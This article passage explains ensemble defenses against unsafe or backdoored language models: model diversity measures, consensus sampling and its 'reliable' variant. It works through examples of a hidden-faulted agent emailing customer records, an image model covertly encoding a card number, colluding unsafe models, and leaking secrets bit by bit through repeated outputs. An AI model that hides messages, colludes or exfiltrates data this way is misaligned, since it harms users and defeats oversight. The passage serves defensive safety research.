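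Combining different models can still work better than combining repeated draws from one. Chen compared votes among three draws from the best model with votes among three different models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated draws and 0.42 for the different models, and the mixed groups scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. This gain depended on the models having similar accuracy. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality, the vote on hard questions was on average 10 points worse than the trio's best member.

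Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose groups without first testing them on the task. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compress together. If C(x) is the size of a compressed text, the distance between answers x and y is

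[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes when joined. The distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. It would be close to 0 if the second answer repeated the first. The researchers repeated the calculation on shuffled text and kept only the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances did not predict, to remove the effect of length and the characters used.

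Researchers took the 200 most diverse of about 500,000 possible groups of five models and compared them with other groups of equal accuracy. A group gave an answer only if at least three of its five models agreed on it. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for the others. Choosing groups whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer errors.

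That is about one wrong answer in ten, at no extra cost once the operator has chosen to run five models. The underlying relationship is modest, though. More distant pairs of models tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but on six the uncertainty range included no effect. The researchers tested questions with short, checkable answers and left agents to later work.

### Consensus sampling

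Voting requires a way to count matching outputs and offers no guarantee about harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead uses the probabilities that several models assign to the same output. An output that is likely under only one model is suspicious, even if nobody can see anything wrong with it.

The operator chooses three numbers: k, the number of models; s, how many of them are assumed to be safe; and R, the maximum number of rounds. The operator does not need to know which models are the safe ones. The method, *consensus sampling*, then works as follows:

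1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these values, divided by the mean of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose that three models are choosing a support agent's next action, with s = 2, and that the third model has a hidden fault.

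| Next action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance, if drawn | Chance of being drawn and accepted in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a photo | 60% | 50% | 30% | 86% | 40% |
| Look up the order | 39.9% | 49.9% | 20% | 82% | 30% |
| Email the customer's records to a stranger | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The harmful email has probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.5 under the three models. The chance of drawing it in a given round is the mean of these, about 0.167. The mean of the two smallest is 0.001, so the chance of accepting the email once drawn is 0.001/0.167, or about 0.6%. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.001, because the mean of all three cancels out, so the third model's 50% doesn't affect the result.

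In general, the chance that a round produces a given output is the mean of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. The sum of these chances over all possible outputs is Z, the chance that a round produces any output. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R. In this example, Z is about 70%.

| Rounds R | Chance of abstaining | Chance of the harmful email | Guaranteed maximum |
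|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.14% | 1% |

The paper guarantees that the risk is "at most R times the average risk of the safest s distributions", where a distribution is one model's probabilities for a fixed prompt. In symbols, for every set U of unsafe outputs,

chance of an output in U ≤ R × (1/s) Σ p₍ᵢ₎(U), summed over i = 1 to s,

where p₍₁₎(U) is the risk of the safest model, p₍₂₎(U) that of the next safest, and so on. A single round cannot exceed the average risk of the safest s models, and R rounds cannot exceed R times that. Nobody has to define U in advance. The bound holds for whatever turns out to be harmful, including dangers that no inspection could reveal.

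One such danger is a message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues used two normal copies of an image model and a third that secretly encoded a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Choosing a copy at random would give a compromised picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling gave none on 30 prompts. Its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The researchers call this a sanity check, and the test was easy because the two normal copies had identical probabilities and the third gave its own pictures a probability of 1.

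### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee is only as good as the safest s models. If a misleading request makes each of the three models 40% likely to send the harmful email, each round has a 40% chance of sending it, and extra rounds make harm more likely unless the method accepts something else first. Voting also fails when the models share an error like this. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models.

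A cautious operator could set s = 1, so that a single safe model is enough. Any one model can then block every output by giving each one zero probability.

The models must also overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. Two safe support agents whose replies are otherwise identical have no overlap if one always begins with "Hello" and the other with "Hi". Kalai and colleagues show that with three models and s = 2, if the two safe models overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This limit is 35% after ten rounds and 4% after thirty, but with thirty rounds the guarantee permits 30 times the safe models' risk. The overlap may also shrink exponentially with the length of the text.

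Consensus sampling works better on short, structured outputs. In a yes-or-no decision, overlap means agreement, and tool calls also leave a model little freedom. An operator could therefore use consensus sampling to choose actions and leave the wording of messages to one model. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that large models could write hints for a small, trusted model, which would then produce the output.

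The software also needs token probabilities from every model, including for outputs that another model wrote, which rules out many commercial services. For a model that reasons before it acts, the probability of an action is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and nobody can compute that sum exactly. Estimating it by drawing 100 actions from each model would usually fail to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero.

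Finally, the bound covers only one output for one prompt. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with the same risks as the example with three rounds, the chance of at least one harmful action is 13%, and the chance that the agent abstains at least once is 93%. An unsafe model can also pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits through each output, which is 2 bits for R = 3, so it could leak the 67-bit card number over 34 outputs. The guarantee does not cover harm that builds up from several individually harmless actions, and the paper leaves extending it to agents as an open question.

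### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. Its alternative, *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes up to s of the outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the output with the largest total.

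The method therefore always produces an output, but the guarantee becomes weaker:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × (risk of the fallback).

The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. That is reasonable when the models overlap well, but when Z is close to zero, the method uses the fallback nearly every time and the bound guarantees very little. In the support example with a single round, the fallback has only one output to return, so the harmful email goes out 16.7% of the time, the same rate as if the operator had picked a model at random. With three rounds, the risk is at most 2.8%, compared with 0.14% for the original method.

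The rule for choosing the fallback is also questionable. With three models and s = 2, it selects the shortlisted output with the highest probability from any single model, but the original method treats a high probability from only one model as a warning.

In simulations, the paper compared the two methods by counting how often the final response came from a safe model. The share from unsafe models follows by subtraction:

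| | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe models in the minority** | | |
| Response from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Response from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| No response | 71.8% | 0% |
| **Unsafe models collude** | | |
| Response from a safe model | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Response from an unsafe model | 15.6% | 32.1% |
| No response | 83.0% | 0% |

The paper presents this as a large gain in safety because it counts an abstention as a failure. A larger share of the responses that users received came from safe models, but the number of responses from unsafe models roughly doubled. The unsafe models were artificial, made by distorting a safe model's probabilities, and a response from an unsafe model isn't necessarily harmful.

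The better method depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. An agent that controls a cooling system may have to act within seconds, so a probably safe action could be better than none. But an agent about to delete a customer's files can wait for a person to check.
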